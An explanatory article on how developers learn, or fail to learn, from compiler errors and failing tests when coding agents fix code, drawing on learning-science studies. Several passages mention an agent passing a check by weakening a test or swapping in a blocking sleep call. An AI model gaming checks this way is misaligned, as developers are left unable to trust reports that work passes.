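# What developers learn from compilers, type checkers and tests when AI writes the code

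## How compilers, type checkers and tests report faults, and who reads the reports

Programmers have long used other programs to find their mistakes, mainly compilers, type checkers, test suites and proof checkers. Each of these is a machine verifier, a program that checks other programs by fixed rules. Anything a verifier reports is verifier feedback, including error messages, warnings, failing tests and passes.

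Until recently, the person who wrote the code usually also read this feedback and made the repair. Now a coding agent can encounter an error and fix it before the developer sees it. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and reacts to their output over many steps without a person typing the code. A chat assistant only answers questions and offers code, which the person must add to the project and run.

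Developers may no longer learn from errors that an agent finds and fixes. If they don't, it is unclear who will later be able to judge whether AI-written code does what it should, and to find out why when it does not.

### What each verifier examines, and what a pass is worth

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, and it stops when the code breaks the rules of the language. How much it checks depends on the language. Python's compiler checks little beyond grammar, so it rejects a missing bracket but accepts a call to a function that does not exist. Passing it shows only that the program can start. Rust's compiler also checks types, so passing it rules out more errors.

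A type checker compares the kinds of values that a program passes around with the kinds that each function accepts, and it does so without running anything. In this Python fragment the author has declared that `double` takes a whole number, and the last line hands it a piece of text:

```python
def double(x: int) -> int:
    return 2 * x

double("3")
```

The type checker mypy reports: `Argument 1 to "double" has incompatible type "str"; expected "int"`. Python would run the line without an error and return the text "33". A pass from a type checker shows that the declared types are consistent wherever the code has declarations, but not that the arithmetic is right. If the author had written `3 * x` by mistake, mypy would not have reported it.

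A test suite runs a program on inputs that the test author chose and compares the results with those the author expected. Understanding Data's *Claude Code Hooks as Automated Quality Gates* gives a typical failure, in which a test of a login function submits valid credentials and should receive the web status code 200 (success) but receives 401 (not authorised). A pass shows only that the program gave the expected results on the chosen inputs, so a login function that returned 200 to everybody would pass this test. Many programming courses use an autograder, a server that runs an instructor's tests on a student's program and returns a score or a list of failures.

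A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee of these tools. Someone writes a specification, a statement in formal logic of what the program must do, and a person or an AI system supplies a proof that the code meets it. The checker rejects any step in the proof that does not follow. If the proof passes, the code meets the specification for every input the specification covers. The specification itself may still be inadequate. For example, if it requires only that a sorting function's output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. All these tools check code against something written beforehand, such as a type declaration, an expected result or a specification, which is one reason human judgement may still be needed after a pass.

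Failure messages vary in how much they explain. A fairly detailed one, from the Rust compiler's test files in Android's source repository, gives an error code, the file, line and column, a copy of the line with the rejected argument underlined, and a note pointing to a second line that contains the called function's requirement. The message shows that two pieces of code conflict but not which one is wrong, since the caller may have passed the wrong thing or the function may be too strict. To decide, the reader has to know what the program is for.

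### One misunderstanding, two messages

Trio is a Python library for programs that keep several activities going at once, such as a web server handling many downloads. Its building block is the async function, which can pause and let other functions run in the meantime. The short program below contains a fault that, according to Trio's *Tutorial*, everyone commits sooner or later:

```python
import trio

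async def pause():
    trio.sleep(2)          # the fault is here
    print("Two seconds have passed")

trio.run(pause)
```

The program is meant to wait two seconds, but it prints its line at once and ends normally. Python raises no exception, and the only sign of trouble is a warning: `RuntimeWarning: coroutine 'sleep' was never awaited`. On PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, the warning may not appear until the next memory clean-up.

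The misunderstanding is that calling an async function runs it, as calling an ordinary function such as `f(2)` does. Calling `trio.sleep(2)` only creates a coroutine object, a kind of prepared call that runs when the program uses the keyword `await`. The program above creates this object and discards it, so it never waits. Changing the call to `await trio.sleep(2)` fixes the program.

Elsewhere the same mistaken idea leads to a very different message. To run async functions side by side, a Trio programmer opens a "nursery" and passes functions to its `start_soon` method:

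```python
nursery.start_soon(pause())    # wrong
nursery.start_soon(pause)      # right
```

The parentheses in the first line make a coroutine object, but `start_soon` needs the function itself, so Trio stops with a TypeError. Trio's author, writing as njs (2017) on Python's issue tracker, posted the error message as it was then worded: Trio "was expecting an async function, but instead it got a coroutine object", followed by the incorrect and correct versions of the line. The fix here is to delete the parentheses.

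So the programmer repairs one fault by adding `await` and the other by removing a pair of parentheses. Someone who has only memorised "put `await` in front" will write `nursery.start_soon(await pause())`, which waits for the pause to finish, passes its result, `None`, to `start_soon` and causes another TypeError. Understanding the difference between a function and a prepared call is enough to repair both faults. It is also enough to repair a third fault in the tutorial, where adding 1 to an un-awaited call fails because Python cannot add a coroutine and a number.

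*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) counted the errors developers encountered while learning Trio with and without a chat assistant. It singles out the warning and the TypeError as errors that force developers to understand the library's key concepts. njs had noticed the same effect and disliked it. Trio's teaching material avoids the word "coroutine", but beginners who forget an `await` then have to study implementation details "to understand this one error case". njs favoured forbidding code that creates a coroutine without awaiting it at once. The complaint is a good reason not to treat every error as valuable practice. Some errors teach a concept that the programmer will need again, some teach a quirk that better design would remove, and a misspelt name teaches almost nothing.

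### Three routes for the same fault

Once the program with the missing `await` has run, the fault can be repaired in three ways. In repair by hand, the developer reads the feedback, finds the cause and changes the code. In passing the error on, the developer sees the feedback and hands it to an AI system to fix. In repair inside the agent's loop, the agent runs the check, reads the result and fixes the code, and the developer may never see the error. The table shows what happens to the fault in each case.

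| Step | Repair by hand | Passing the error on | Repair inside the agent's loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check runs | Sees the warning and the missing pause. Decides to investigate. Could learn that a program can end normally and still be wrong. | Sees the same. Decides to copy the warning to the AI. Could learn the same, given a moment's attention. | Sees a line in a log, or nothing. Decided earlier which checks the agent should run. Could learn something only by opening the log. |
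| Someone looks for the cause | Sees the code and the documentation. Decides which explanation fits. Could learn what a coroutine is. | Sees an explanation, if the AI gives one. Decides whether to read it. Could learn the cause at second hand. | Sees at most a passing summary. Usually decides nothing. Could learn the cause by stopping to ask. |
| The code changes | Decides where `await` goes. Could learn which calls need it. | Sees the new line. Decides whether to accept it. Could learn by comparing old and new. | Sees the change in a list of edits, often at the end. Decides whether to read it. Could learn by working out why the word is there. |
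| The check runs again | Sees whether the guess was right. Decides whether to look further. Could learn to correct a wrong idea. | Sees whether the AI's fix worked. Decides whether to ask again. Could learn how far to trust it. | Sees a report of success. Decides whether to accept the work. Could learn that there was a fault. |

These entries use "could" because developers who repair faults by hand have a chance to learn from them but may not take it. Trio's own advice for the first route is that the "never awaited" warning always means a missing `await`, so developers should find where it belongs, add it and ignore any other errors that appear with the warning. A developer can follow that rule for years without knowing what a coroutine is.

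Developers also pass errors on in different ways. One query that Shen and Tamkin recorded was a raw Python error report pasted into the chat. Another developer might paste the same report and ask why the error occurred. Both will probably get working code, but the second has also asked for the knowledge that carries over to the `start_soon` case. Either way, the developer must at least notice that something failed, which the agent's loop doesn't require.

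### How a coding agent checks and retries

A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, carries out actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the developer's request, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a shell command. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the earlier text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user with no further tool request, and control returns to the developer. A single request from a developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

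A compiler error or a failing test therefore reaches the model as more text at the end of its prompt. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* takes the request to fix the failing tests in a login file and follows it through four rounds:

1. The model asks for the tests, the harness runs them, and three failures come back.
2. The model asks for the source file and the test file, and receives their contents.
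3. The model edits the source file and asks for the tests again. All three pass.
4. The model writes one line to the person: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

A developer only has to read that last line, which gives the outcome and a rough location. To learn what the bug was and why it made three tests fail, the developer would have to look in the edited file or the session record.

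Agents write tests as well as run them. *AI Agentic Programming*, a survey by Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025), describes an agent that is asked to build a small web service. It writes the code and the tests, runs the tests with pytest, changes the code when a test fails and repeats until everything passes. Other checks run without a request from the model. According to Nous Research's *Language Server Protocol (LSP)*, the company's Hermes agent gets a report after every edit listing the type errors, undefined names and missing imports that the edit introduced. Some of those reports come from pyright, a Python type checker whose standard rules flag async calls that are not awaited. The agent can then add the missing `await` before the program first runs.

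Without a check of this sort, the Trio fault is easy to miss. The faulty program ends normally, so an agent that looks only for a crash would count the run as a success. A test that requires the pause to last at least two seconds would catch the fault, but the agent could pass that test by replacing `trio.sleep(2)` with Python's ordinary `time.sleep(2)`. That call blocks the single thread on which Trio runs all the program's activities, so everything else freezes during the wait, which defeats the purpose of using Trio. Noticing this takes someone who knows what `await` is for, or a further test written by such a person.

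Vendors advise developers to set up checks so that they can stop watching the agent. Anthropic's *Best practices* for its agent Claude Code calls a runnable check "the difference between a session you watch and one you walk away from", and warns that without one, every mistake remains until the developer notices it. A developer can also install a script that keeps the agent from finishing while a check fails, but Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row, so a session can finish without passing. The stated aim in *Give Claude a feedback loop*, Anthropic's course for engineers, is for Claude to fix its own mistakes before an engineer sees them, so that what reaches the engineer has already passed.

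The same course warns that an agent must not be able to weaken the test it is trying to pass, and recommends blocking edits to test files during a repair. For bug fixes, it has the agent first write a test that reproduces the bug, and the test should fail for the reason the engineer expects. Unlike most of the advice, this requires the engineer to have a theory of the fault and compare it with an actual failure before the agent changes the code.

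Developers can still follow the agent's loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that they can interrupt at any point and that the program saves every message and tool result to a file. In manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit and shell command. Recent versions instead start terminal sessions in an automatic mode, where a second model screens most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the developer. Even when asked, developers may not read what they approve. Anthropic concedes that by the tenth approval people are just clicking through. In the setup that Understanding Data describes for the failing login test, the agent reads the expected and received values, but the developer sees a short notice that a check failed and must press a key combination to see those values.

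Some developers have stopped reading the code as well. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes vibe coding as a way of working in which people judge AI-written software by watching what it does, without inspecting it line by line. It calls the human an "arbiter" of quality. The reports may also change to suit agents. Wang and colleagues observe that compilers and debuggers hide their internal states to spare human users, and argue that agents need structured access to those states to trace a failure to its source. Messages designed this way would help agents more but might help curious beginners less.

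### Performance and learning

All three routes can end in the same working program, so the program cannot show what its developer learned. Performance is how well someone does a task at the time, with whatever help is available, while learning is a lasting gain in what that person can do later without the help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) traces the distinction to a 2015 work by the psychologists Soderstrom and Bjork, and argues that almost all the data now collected on AI use measure performance. Usage records show people using skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones, and the controlled studies that can measure this are small.

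Cognitive offloading means using a tool to do mental work you would otherwise do yourself. It is generally fine, and every programmer who uses a compiler offloads the translation into machine instructions. With verifier feedback, the work that may be offloaded is the diagnosis, in which a developer goes from a message like "never awaited" to understanding what a call does. Shen and Tamkin, whose participants worked with a chat assistant, expect agents to increase offloading because they require even less human participation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* interprets the trials so far as suggesting that how people and AI divide the mental work matters more than the technology itself.

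A developer who submits a correct Trio program may have understood coroutines for years, learned them that afternoon, or only watched an agent add a missing `await`. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to ask the developer some time later, without the agent's help, why `nursery.start_soon(pause())` fails.

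## What learning research predicts about feedback on someone else's work

Long before coding agents existed, psychologists compared people who worked out an answer with people who only read it. Their results are mixed, but several of the experiments varied the things that separate the three routes for a fault, such as who finds the error, who corrects it and how soon the learner hears of it.

### Producing an answer and reading it

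Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested whether people remember a word better if they produce it themselves. In their first experiment, 24 students each saw 100 cards. For half the students, each card showed a word and the first letter of another, such as "rapid" and "f". They knew the rule for each set of cards, in this case "synonym", and had to say the missing word, "fast". The other students read both words aloud. The clues left almost no choice of answer, so both groups said the same words.

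On a recognition test immediately afterwards, the students who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their answers. This advantage, which psychologists call the generation effect, appeared under all five rules. It also appeared in a second experiment among students who did not know a test was coming.

In a third experiment, which used rhyming words, producing a word improved recognition of that word but not of the clue. The benefit therefore probably does not come from attending more closely to the whole card. By analogy, a developer who copies an error message into a prompt may remember the prompt but not the cause of the error.

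The analogy is loose because the students in the first experiment hardly struggled, with a median error rate of 6%, and recognising "fast" on a list is very different from understanding a coroutine. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* extended the finding to arithmetic practice and invented words, which is closer to learning a skill but still different from debugging.

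### Training that invites mistakes

Error management training applies a similar idea to practical skills. Trainees get basic information about a task, hear that mistakes are a useful part of learning, and then explore the task for themselves. The usual alternative is detailed instructions that keep them from making mistakes.

*Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. It measured the benefit with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Overall, d was 0.44 in favour of error management training. It was 0.56 for performance after training, and 0.80 for tasks that differed in structure from the ones the trainees had practised. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.80 means that the average person trained this way does better than about 79% of the comparison group.

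The last figure matters most for overseeing AI-written code, because an overseer will encounter faults that weren't in any training exercise. The benefit was also larger after training than during it, so anyone who judged the method by performance during training would have underrated it.

Mistakes alone do not seem to produce the gain. In *Integrating Errors into the Training Process*, Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues randomly assigned 87 people to three ways of learning a computer program. One group could make errors and got rules of thumb that presented them as something to learn from, a second could make errors but got no such advice, and a third had training that prevented errors. The group that got the advice did better than the other two. Developers facing a failing test and a deadline rarely get such encouragement, so repairing code by hand at work may teach them less than the meta-analysis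 suggests.

### Failing oneself or watching someone else fail

People in all these training studies made their own mistakes, whereas a coding agent makes most of the mistakes when it writes the code. The closest research to that situation comes from mathematics lessons.

*Learning from productive failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes a method in which students attempt a problem before they are taught the concept it requires. They usually fail, and a teacher then explains the concept. *Comparing Learning From Productive Failure and Vicarious Failure* (Kapur, 2014) tested whether students need to make the failed attempts themselves. The participants were 136 eighth-grade students in Singapore who had not yet learned about variance, a measure of spread. Some tried to invent solutions to a problem that required it, while others evaluated the first group's faulty solutions. Everyone then had the same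 lesson.

The students whose own attempts had failed did better on conceptual understanding and transfer to new problems, and equally well on routine calculation. They also reported more mental effort and more interest in learning the correct solution.

Later experiments had different results. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021) found that solving problems before a lesson prepared students no better than studying either of two kinds of example. Students who observed the whole process of another student failing even did better than those who failed themselves. The observers used their prior knowledge to get more from the lesson, but prior knowledge made no difference to the test scores of students who failed themselves. *Productive versus vicarious failure* (2022) found that students' own attempts and another student's attempts prepared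 them equally well.

If the later results hold for programming, developers could learn as much from the record of an agent's failed attempts as from their own. But the observers in these experiments studied the failed attempts and then had a lesson on the concept. A developer who reads only "all three tests pass now" doesn't see the failed attempts or get a lesson.

### Who controls the feedback

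Most experiments on feedback in programming come from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers built the Lisp Tutor to teach the programming language LISP. The tutor compared each symbol a student typed with correct solutions and could comment immediately.

In *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, Corbett and Anderson (1990) assigned 55 students to one of four conditions for the first two lessons, which contained 20 exercises. The standard version of the tutor interrupted students when they made an error, explained it, deleted the wrong code and made them try again. A second version put the wrong code in bold type and let students decide what to do. A third checked the code only when students asked. The remaining students had no tutor but could load their program into LISP and test it, so they had only ordinary verifier feedback.

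Corbett and Anderson repeated the comparison in 1991 over five lessons, the last on recursion. The table gives the average scores from both experiments and the exercise times from the first.

| Version | 1990 post-test | 1990 time per exercise | 1991 post-tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback, correction required | 55% | 4.6 min | 55% |
| Errors flagged, student decides | 75% | 3.9 min | 55% |
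| Feedback on request | 75% | 4.5 min | 58% |
| No tutor | 70% | 4.5 min | 43% |

In 1990 neither the scores nor the times differed significantly between the groups, even after adjusting for ability. This is weak evidence of no effect because the groups were small, absences and dropouts had left them unequal, and the lowest score was 20 points below the highest.

The 1991 experiment was more informative. Students with any version of the tutor had to reach a correct solution before moving on, while those without one could give up and failed to solve about a quarter of the exercises (Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*). The three tutored groups learned about equally well, and all did better than the untutored group. Students with immediate feedback finished the exercises in about a third of the time untutored students took, and the other two tutored groups fell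 in between. *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring* (Corbett and Anderson, 2001) reports the same pattern, with the immediate-feedback group finishing fastest.

Corbett and Anderson concluded that learning depends on the product of problem solving, not on the process. On this view, if two students end up with the same code and the same understanding of it, it does not matter how they got there. Applied to coding agents, this would mean that a developer who understands the agent's repair loses nothing by not having searched for it. But the developer has to understand the repair, and the study did not test whether people gain that understanding by watching a machine write, break and fix a program. Even with the strictest tutor, which deleted errors, students normally had to write the replacement themselves.

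In an earlier comparison by Anderson, Conrad and Corbett, explanations in the messages helped students work faster but produced no measurable gain in learning. Students who received an explanation fixed 65% of their errors at the first attempt, against 38% for students who learned only that they were wrong. On the final exam, the two groups scored 76% and 80% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

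When students could request feedback, only 3 of 11 ever asked the tutor to check their code. The students without a tutor rated the exercises easiest and believed they had learned the material best, although their ratings had little relation to their scores. Corbett and Anderson suggest that an exercise feels harder the more feedback points out students' errors. A developer whose agent fixes its own errors out of sight might therefore find the work easy and overestimate how much of it they understand.

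### Dependence on feedback

Feedback can also help so much during practice that people come to rely on it. Schmidt and colleagues (1989) had people practise a precise movement without being able to see how well they had done. Participants who received feedback after every attempt improved quickly, but once the feedback stopped, they did worse than people who had received it less often. According to the guidance hypothesis, constant feedback steers learners so well that they never learn to detect and correct their own errors.

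Schooler and Anderson (1990), in *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*, tested the hypothesis on beginners in LISP. On the first day, a tutor gave feedback on errors either immediately or later. On the second day, the tutor gave no feedback, and the students had only LISP's own terse messages.

In the first experiment, students with immediate feedback finished the training about 40% faster and did no worse the next day. However, the "delayed" feedback came as soon as an expression was complete, so students had little time to correct themselves. In the second experiment, with 32 participants, the delayed-feedback group got feedback only after pressing a key to say they had finished. These students corrected 37% of their own errors during training. On the test they made 22 errors on average, against 45 for the immediate-feedback group, and took about two-thirds as long.

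In a third experiment, also with 32 participants, students trained with delayed feedback made 18 errors, and those trained with immediate feedback made 34. The delayed group corrected 34% of their own errors on the test, compared with 14% for the immediate group. The delayed group also spent longer on the first step of each solution, which Schooler and Anderson interpreted as a sign of planning.

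One student's remarks, recorded while he worked with immediate feedback, show how the dependence might arise. The student, RM, had a sound plan for getting the second item out of a list but typed its two functions in the wrong order. The tutor told him which function it expected, and he entered it without knowing why and lost track of his plan. When the tutor later asked for `tail`, which had been part of that plan, he said, "So since it wants tail, I'll give it tail." He did work out why the expression was right when he looked at it nearly finished, but nothing required him to. A developer who accepts an agent's fix is in much the same position, since they can move on without working out why it is right.

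These results are hard to reconcile with those of Corbett and Anderson, who found no lasting harm from immediate feedback. The difference may depend partly on which skill was tested. Corbett and colleagues accept that immediate feedback on writing a program takes away practice in debugging. They cite an experiment by Reiser and colleagues (1995) in which students who learned by exploring became better debuggers than students given immediate feedback, but only if they had a strong background in mathematics and programming. However, Schooler and Anderson had students write code in their test, so the skill tested cannot be the whole explanation. Their groups were also small.

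Delaying feedback has also helped in a real course. In *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences*, Mullet, Butler and colleagues varied when engineering students got feedback on homework. Those who waited a week did better on new exam problems about the same concepts, although students believed that immediate feedback helped them more.

Programmers can safely depend on a compiler's messages, because the compiler will still be available. Depending on an agent's diagnosis is riskier, because an agent can misdiagnose a fault, and some faults pass every check. One such fault is calling `time.sleep(2)` in a Trio program, which freezes every other task during the pause. Finding it takes the error-detection skill that Schooler and Anderson's immediate-feedback group seems to have lacked.

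### The case for showing beginners the answer

Cognitive load theory, developed by the psychologist John Sweller, gives a serious reason to doubt that beginners should struggle. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items. A beginner looking for a bug has to keep in mind what the program should do, what it did and which explanations are still possible, which leaves little capacity for noticing the general principle. Reading a solution with its steps laid out takes less working memory, so more attention can go to why the steps work.

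Sweller and Cooper (1985), in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, compared students who studied solved equations with students who solved similar ones unaided. The students with worked examples spent less time learning and later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors, a result known as the worked-example effect. The benefit appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples. Error management training, by contrast, had its largest effect on unfamiliar tasks.

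A beginner who has never heard of coroutines and reads that one "was never awaited" may guess for half an hour and end up with an `await` in the right place without knowing why it works. The beginner may learn more in a minute if an AI system adds the `await` and explains that the call had only prepared the function to run.

The time students spend revising also affects how much they learn. Kumar studied six semesters of data from two programming tutors on loops, which flagged errors and let students revise their answers. Students who were new to the concepts learned less when they could make more revisions, because they got through fewer problems. Once they knew the concepts better, extra revisions did no harm. Spending an afternoon looking for a missing bracket wastes time in the same way, but far more of it. The Carnegie Mellon tutors largely avoided this waste with an editor that handled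 much of the surface syntax, so students could think about what the program should do.

A bare verdict of "wrong" can be worse than no feedback when guessing again takes little effort. The Hechinger Report, describing a review of computer feedback led by Van der Kleij, writes that simply marking answers wrong was the least effective form. Students tended to click on other answers without thinking until one passed. Writing a new LISP expression takes more thought than clicking, which may be why flagging errors worked well enough at Carnegie Mellon. But a developer can get another attempt from the AI by pasting in the error, which is closer to clicking.

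Worked examples help less as people learn. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples*, Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) taught trade apprentices to write control programs for relay circuits. Inexperienced apprentices benefited more from worked examples, but as they gained knowledge this advantage disappeared, and eventually they benefited more from solving problems. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already knows a procedure gains little from reading it again, and has to reconcile the explanation with knowledge that was already sufficient. Kumar's and Reiser's results fit this pattern, since in both, working through errors suited the students who knew more.

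Learners can benefit from studying incorrect examples. In *The Effectiveness of Using Incorrect Examples to Support Learning about Decimal Magnitude* (Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2012), 74 fourth- and fifth-graders compared either two correct examples or a correct example with an incorrect one. The children who saw incorrect examples learned more concepts and procedures and gave up more misconceptions, whatever their prior knowledge. In *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples* (Große and Renkl, 2007), which used probability problems, the benefit depended on prior knowledge. A mixture of correct and incorrect solutions improved transfer to new problems for learners with good prior knowledge, but weaker learners did better with only correct solutions, unless the material marked where the error was.

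Even so, plain correct examples may be more efficient. McLaren and colleagues (2016) taught high-school chemistry with worked examples, erroneous examples, tutored problems or untutored problems. Test scores were about equal, but worked examples took roughly half the time or less.

An agent's session record contains many erroneous examples, each with its correction. But the agent did not choose them to illustrate a misconception, and it is rarely clear which line of a long log contains the important error. Going by Große and Renkl's results, an experienced developer could still learn from the record, but a beginner would need someone to point out the error first.

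### From laboratory tasks to programming

The motor experiments apply least to programming. Corbett and colleagues point out that Schmidt's participants could not see the result of a movement. With feedback after every attempt, they could succeed by adjusting the last movement while it was fresh in memory, so the feedback changed the task. A programmer can run the code at any time and study the program on the screen. The case for the guidance hypothesis in programming therefore rests on Schooler and Anderson's small experiments.

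Mathematics is closer to programming, because in both subjects a learner can follow a procedure correctly without knowing why it works, as when a developer adds `await` out of habit. But the failure experiments gave students a single well-posed problem and then a lesson, and a working developer usually gets neither. A real fault may involve several files that someone else wrote, and nobody can say in advance which concept the developer will learn from it.

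The LISP experiments are the best match, though their participants were beginners writing very short programs. This research is a safer guide to the direction of an effect than to its size, and there is no reason to expect that letting software engineers fix their own compiler errors would produce a d of 0.80.

### What each theory predicts for the three routes

The table applies each account to a developer who has just encountered a fault. Its entries are inferences, since none of the experiments had a condition in which a machine wrote and repaired the code.

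| Account | Repair by hand | Passing the error on | Repair inside the agent's loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation effect | Remembers the diagnosis | Remembers the request, less of the diagnosis | Remembers little |
| Error management | Copes better with new kinds of fault, if mistakes are welcome | Gains only by exploring the cause | No gain |
| Kapur's 2014 result | Best preparation for an explanation | Weaker, even if the developer studies the failure | Weaker still, and nothing if the failure stays hidden |
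| Later vicarious-failure results | Good preparation for an explanation | As good, if the developer studies the failure | As good, if the developer reads the record |
| Guidance hypothesis | Learns to detect and correct errors | Relies on the AI for the diagnosis | Relies on the agent to notice the fault too |
| Corbett and Anderson's product account | Learns, if the repair succeeds | Learns as much in less time, if the fix makes sense to them | The same, if they study the fix |
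| Cognitive load | Beginners struggle, experienced developers gain | Beginners gain from an explained fix | Beginners gain only if they study the fix |

The research conflicts most sharply over how to help a beginner with a fault that depends on an unfamiliar concept, such as the missing `await`. Error management and Kapur's 2014 result favour letting the beginner try first, while cognitive load theory favours showing the repair with an explanation. Kapur's method also ends with an explanation, so part of the disagreement is about when to give it.

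The disagreement is smaller for experienced developers, because even cognitive load theory recommends that they solve the problem themselves. On the product account, reading a repair is still enough, but the guidance hypothesis predicts that developers who read it will be worse at catching the next fault alone. Asking them to explain the repaired line could miss that difference. Giving them a program with an unreported fault, and no agent to help, would be more likely to reveal it.

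The accounts make nearly the same predictions about a misspelt name, so the agent may as well fix it. None of them predicts that a developer will learn from a repair they never look at.

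## Compiler messages and failing tests in programming courses before AI

Before AI systems could repair code, a student whose program failed to compile had to fix it, get help or give up. Researchers recorded what students did, including where they looked and how many seconds they waited before trying again. These records show how people used verifier feedback when they had to fix the code themselves. They show less about what people learned, because most studies counted errors or scores and did not test students afterwards.

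### Reading the message

Programmers can learn from a message only if they read it. In *Do Developers Read Compiler Error Messages?*, Barik, Smith and colleagues (2017) tracked the eye movements of 56 students on software engineering courses, who had an average of 1.4 years of professional experience. Each student tried to fix ten faults planted in an open-source Java library, with up to five minutes per fault. The researchers chose errors that had been common and slow to fix in 26 million builds at Google. Participants worked in the Eclipse code editor and could not search the web, and nobody told them whether their repairs were right.

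The participants did read the error messages. The eye tracker recorded fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Although the message was often a single line, 13% to 25% of fixations fell on error messages, depending on the fault, and 65% to 80% fell on the code. Fixations on messages lasted 419 milliseconds on average, compared with 394 for code and, in earlier research, 275 for English prose. People fixate for longer on harder text, so Barik and colleagues concluded that error messages are about as hard to read as code. They suggest one reason may be the constant switching between English and Java, as in "The method get() is undefined for the type Queue<E>".

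The more often participants went back to a message, the less likely they were to repair the fault correctly, but this explained only a small part of the variation in success (R² = 0.16). Some of the correlation may reflect harder faults, which would make people go back to the message however well it was written.

Reading a message did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. One of the planted faults was a method with a misspelt name, which in simplified form looked like this:

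```java
@Override
public List<E> sublist(int from, int to)    // should be subList
```

The programmer writes `@Override` to declare that this method replaces an inherited one with the same name. No inherited method was named `sublist`, so the compiler reported that the method "must override or implement a supertype method". Only 2 of 55 participants corrected the spelling. Another 47 removed the error but left the fault in place, either by deleting `@Override` or by adding an empty `sublist` method to the parent class. The remaining six ran out of time or gave up.

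Deleting `@Override` makes the code compile because it removes the declaration that the compiler was checking. A person who does this takes the same kind of shortcut as an agent that weakens the test it is trying to pass, which Anthropic's course warns engineers to prevent.

In another task, the researchers had deleted a method from a parent class, and the compiler reported the method as missing from each of two child classes. Of 54 participants, 49 added it to both children, as the messages suggested, and only one restored it to the parent. Carelessness does not seem to explain the wrong repairs. Across all the tasks, wrong repairs took about 20 seconds longer than correct ones, and participants did well when the message pointed to the real cause. For example, all 55 repaired a fault in which two types were in the wrong order.

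These participants were repairing code that someone else had written, like a developer who takes over AI-written code and finds that it does not compile. Most of them could make a compiler error disappear within five minutes, but in the two hardest tasks almost nobody found the cause.

### Recompiling until the error goes away

Jadud (2006), in *Methods and Tools for Exploring Novice Compilation Behaviour*, studied first-year students at the University of Kent as they worked on their own programs. The students were learning Java in BlueJ, an editor for beginners that shows one error at a time. Over two academic years, Jadud saved a copy of a student's program each time the student compiled it in a campus laboratory, collecting more than 42,000 snapshots.

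After an error, students commonly spent only a few seconds reading the message, changing something and compiling again. Once the program compiled, they often spent minutes adding new code. They seemed to write a lot at once and then try to fix all the errors together. Jadud thought this strategy worked badly for many of them.

One of the weaker students, whom Jadud calls Neville, was writing a method to list the notes in a notebook program. It began like this:

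```java
public void listAllNotes()

int indexNum
{
```

The declaration of `indexNum` belongs after the opening brace, because everything a method does has to be inside its braces. The compiler's message was `';' expected`. Neville added a semicolon after `indexNum` and compiled again, but the message stayed the same. Three seconds later he added another semicolon at the end of the first line, which produced a different and less helpful message. He then compiled the program again without changing it. Thirteen minutes into the session, he had removed both semicolons, leaving the code as it was when he started.

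Next Neville turned the declaration into a comment, so the compiler ignored it. Jadud saw this strategy so often that he named it "remove the error". This cleared the message but caused further errors, because the method needed the variable. Neville put the declaration in the right place about half an hour after he had misplaced it. The snapshots do not show whether he worked this out himself or somebody told him.

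Neville spent half an hour trying to repair the fault by hand and ended with a working program. This doesn't show whether he learned where a method's body begins, or anything else he could use the following week.

In his conference talk *Exploring Novice Compilation Behavior* (2006), Jadud rejected the complaint that students who recompile frequently are lazily letting the compiler think for them. He argued that professionals do the same. The comparison is fair as far as performance goes, but a first-year student who relies on the compiler to find a missing brace may not yet know what braces are for, as a professional does.

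### The error quotient

Jadud wanted a number that would show which students were stuck, and proposed the error quotient. The calculation takes each pair of consecutive compilations in a session. If both ended in an error, the pair scores 8 points, and if both errors were also of the same type, it scores 3 more. All other pairs score 0. The quotient is the total divided by the highest possible total, which is 11 points for every pair. For a session of *n* compilations with pair scores *s*, this gives:

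EQ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ₋₁) / (11 × (n − 1))

The table works through an invented session of five compilations, which contains four pairs.

| Compilation | Result | Score for the pair it forms with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing semicolon | None |
| 2 | Missing semicolon | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| 3 | Unknown variable | 8 |
| 4 | No error | 0 |
| 5 | Unknown variable | 0 |

The total is 19 out of a possible 44, so the error quotient is about 0.43. Jadud explains in *A First Look at Novice Compilation Behaviour Using BlueJ* (2005) that a quotient of 0 means the student fixed every error at the next attempt, and a quotient of 1 means every compilation ended in the same error.

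The fifth compilation shows why the quotient is a poor measure of learning. The student had fixed the unknown-variable error and then made the same type of error again, which suggests that they learned little from the first fix. The repeated mistake adds nothing to the score because a successful compilation came in between. A student who copies every fix from a neighbour and one who understands each error at once would both score 0.

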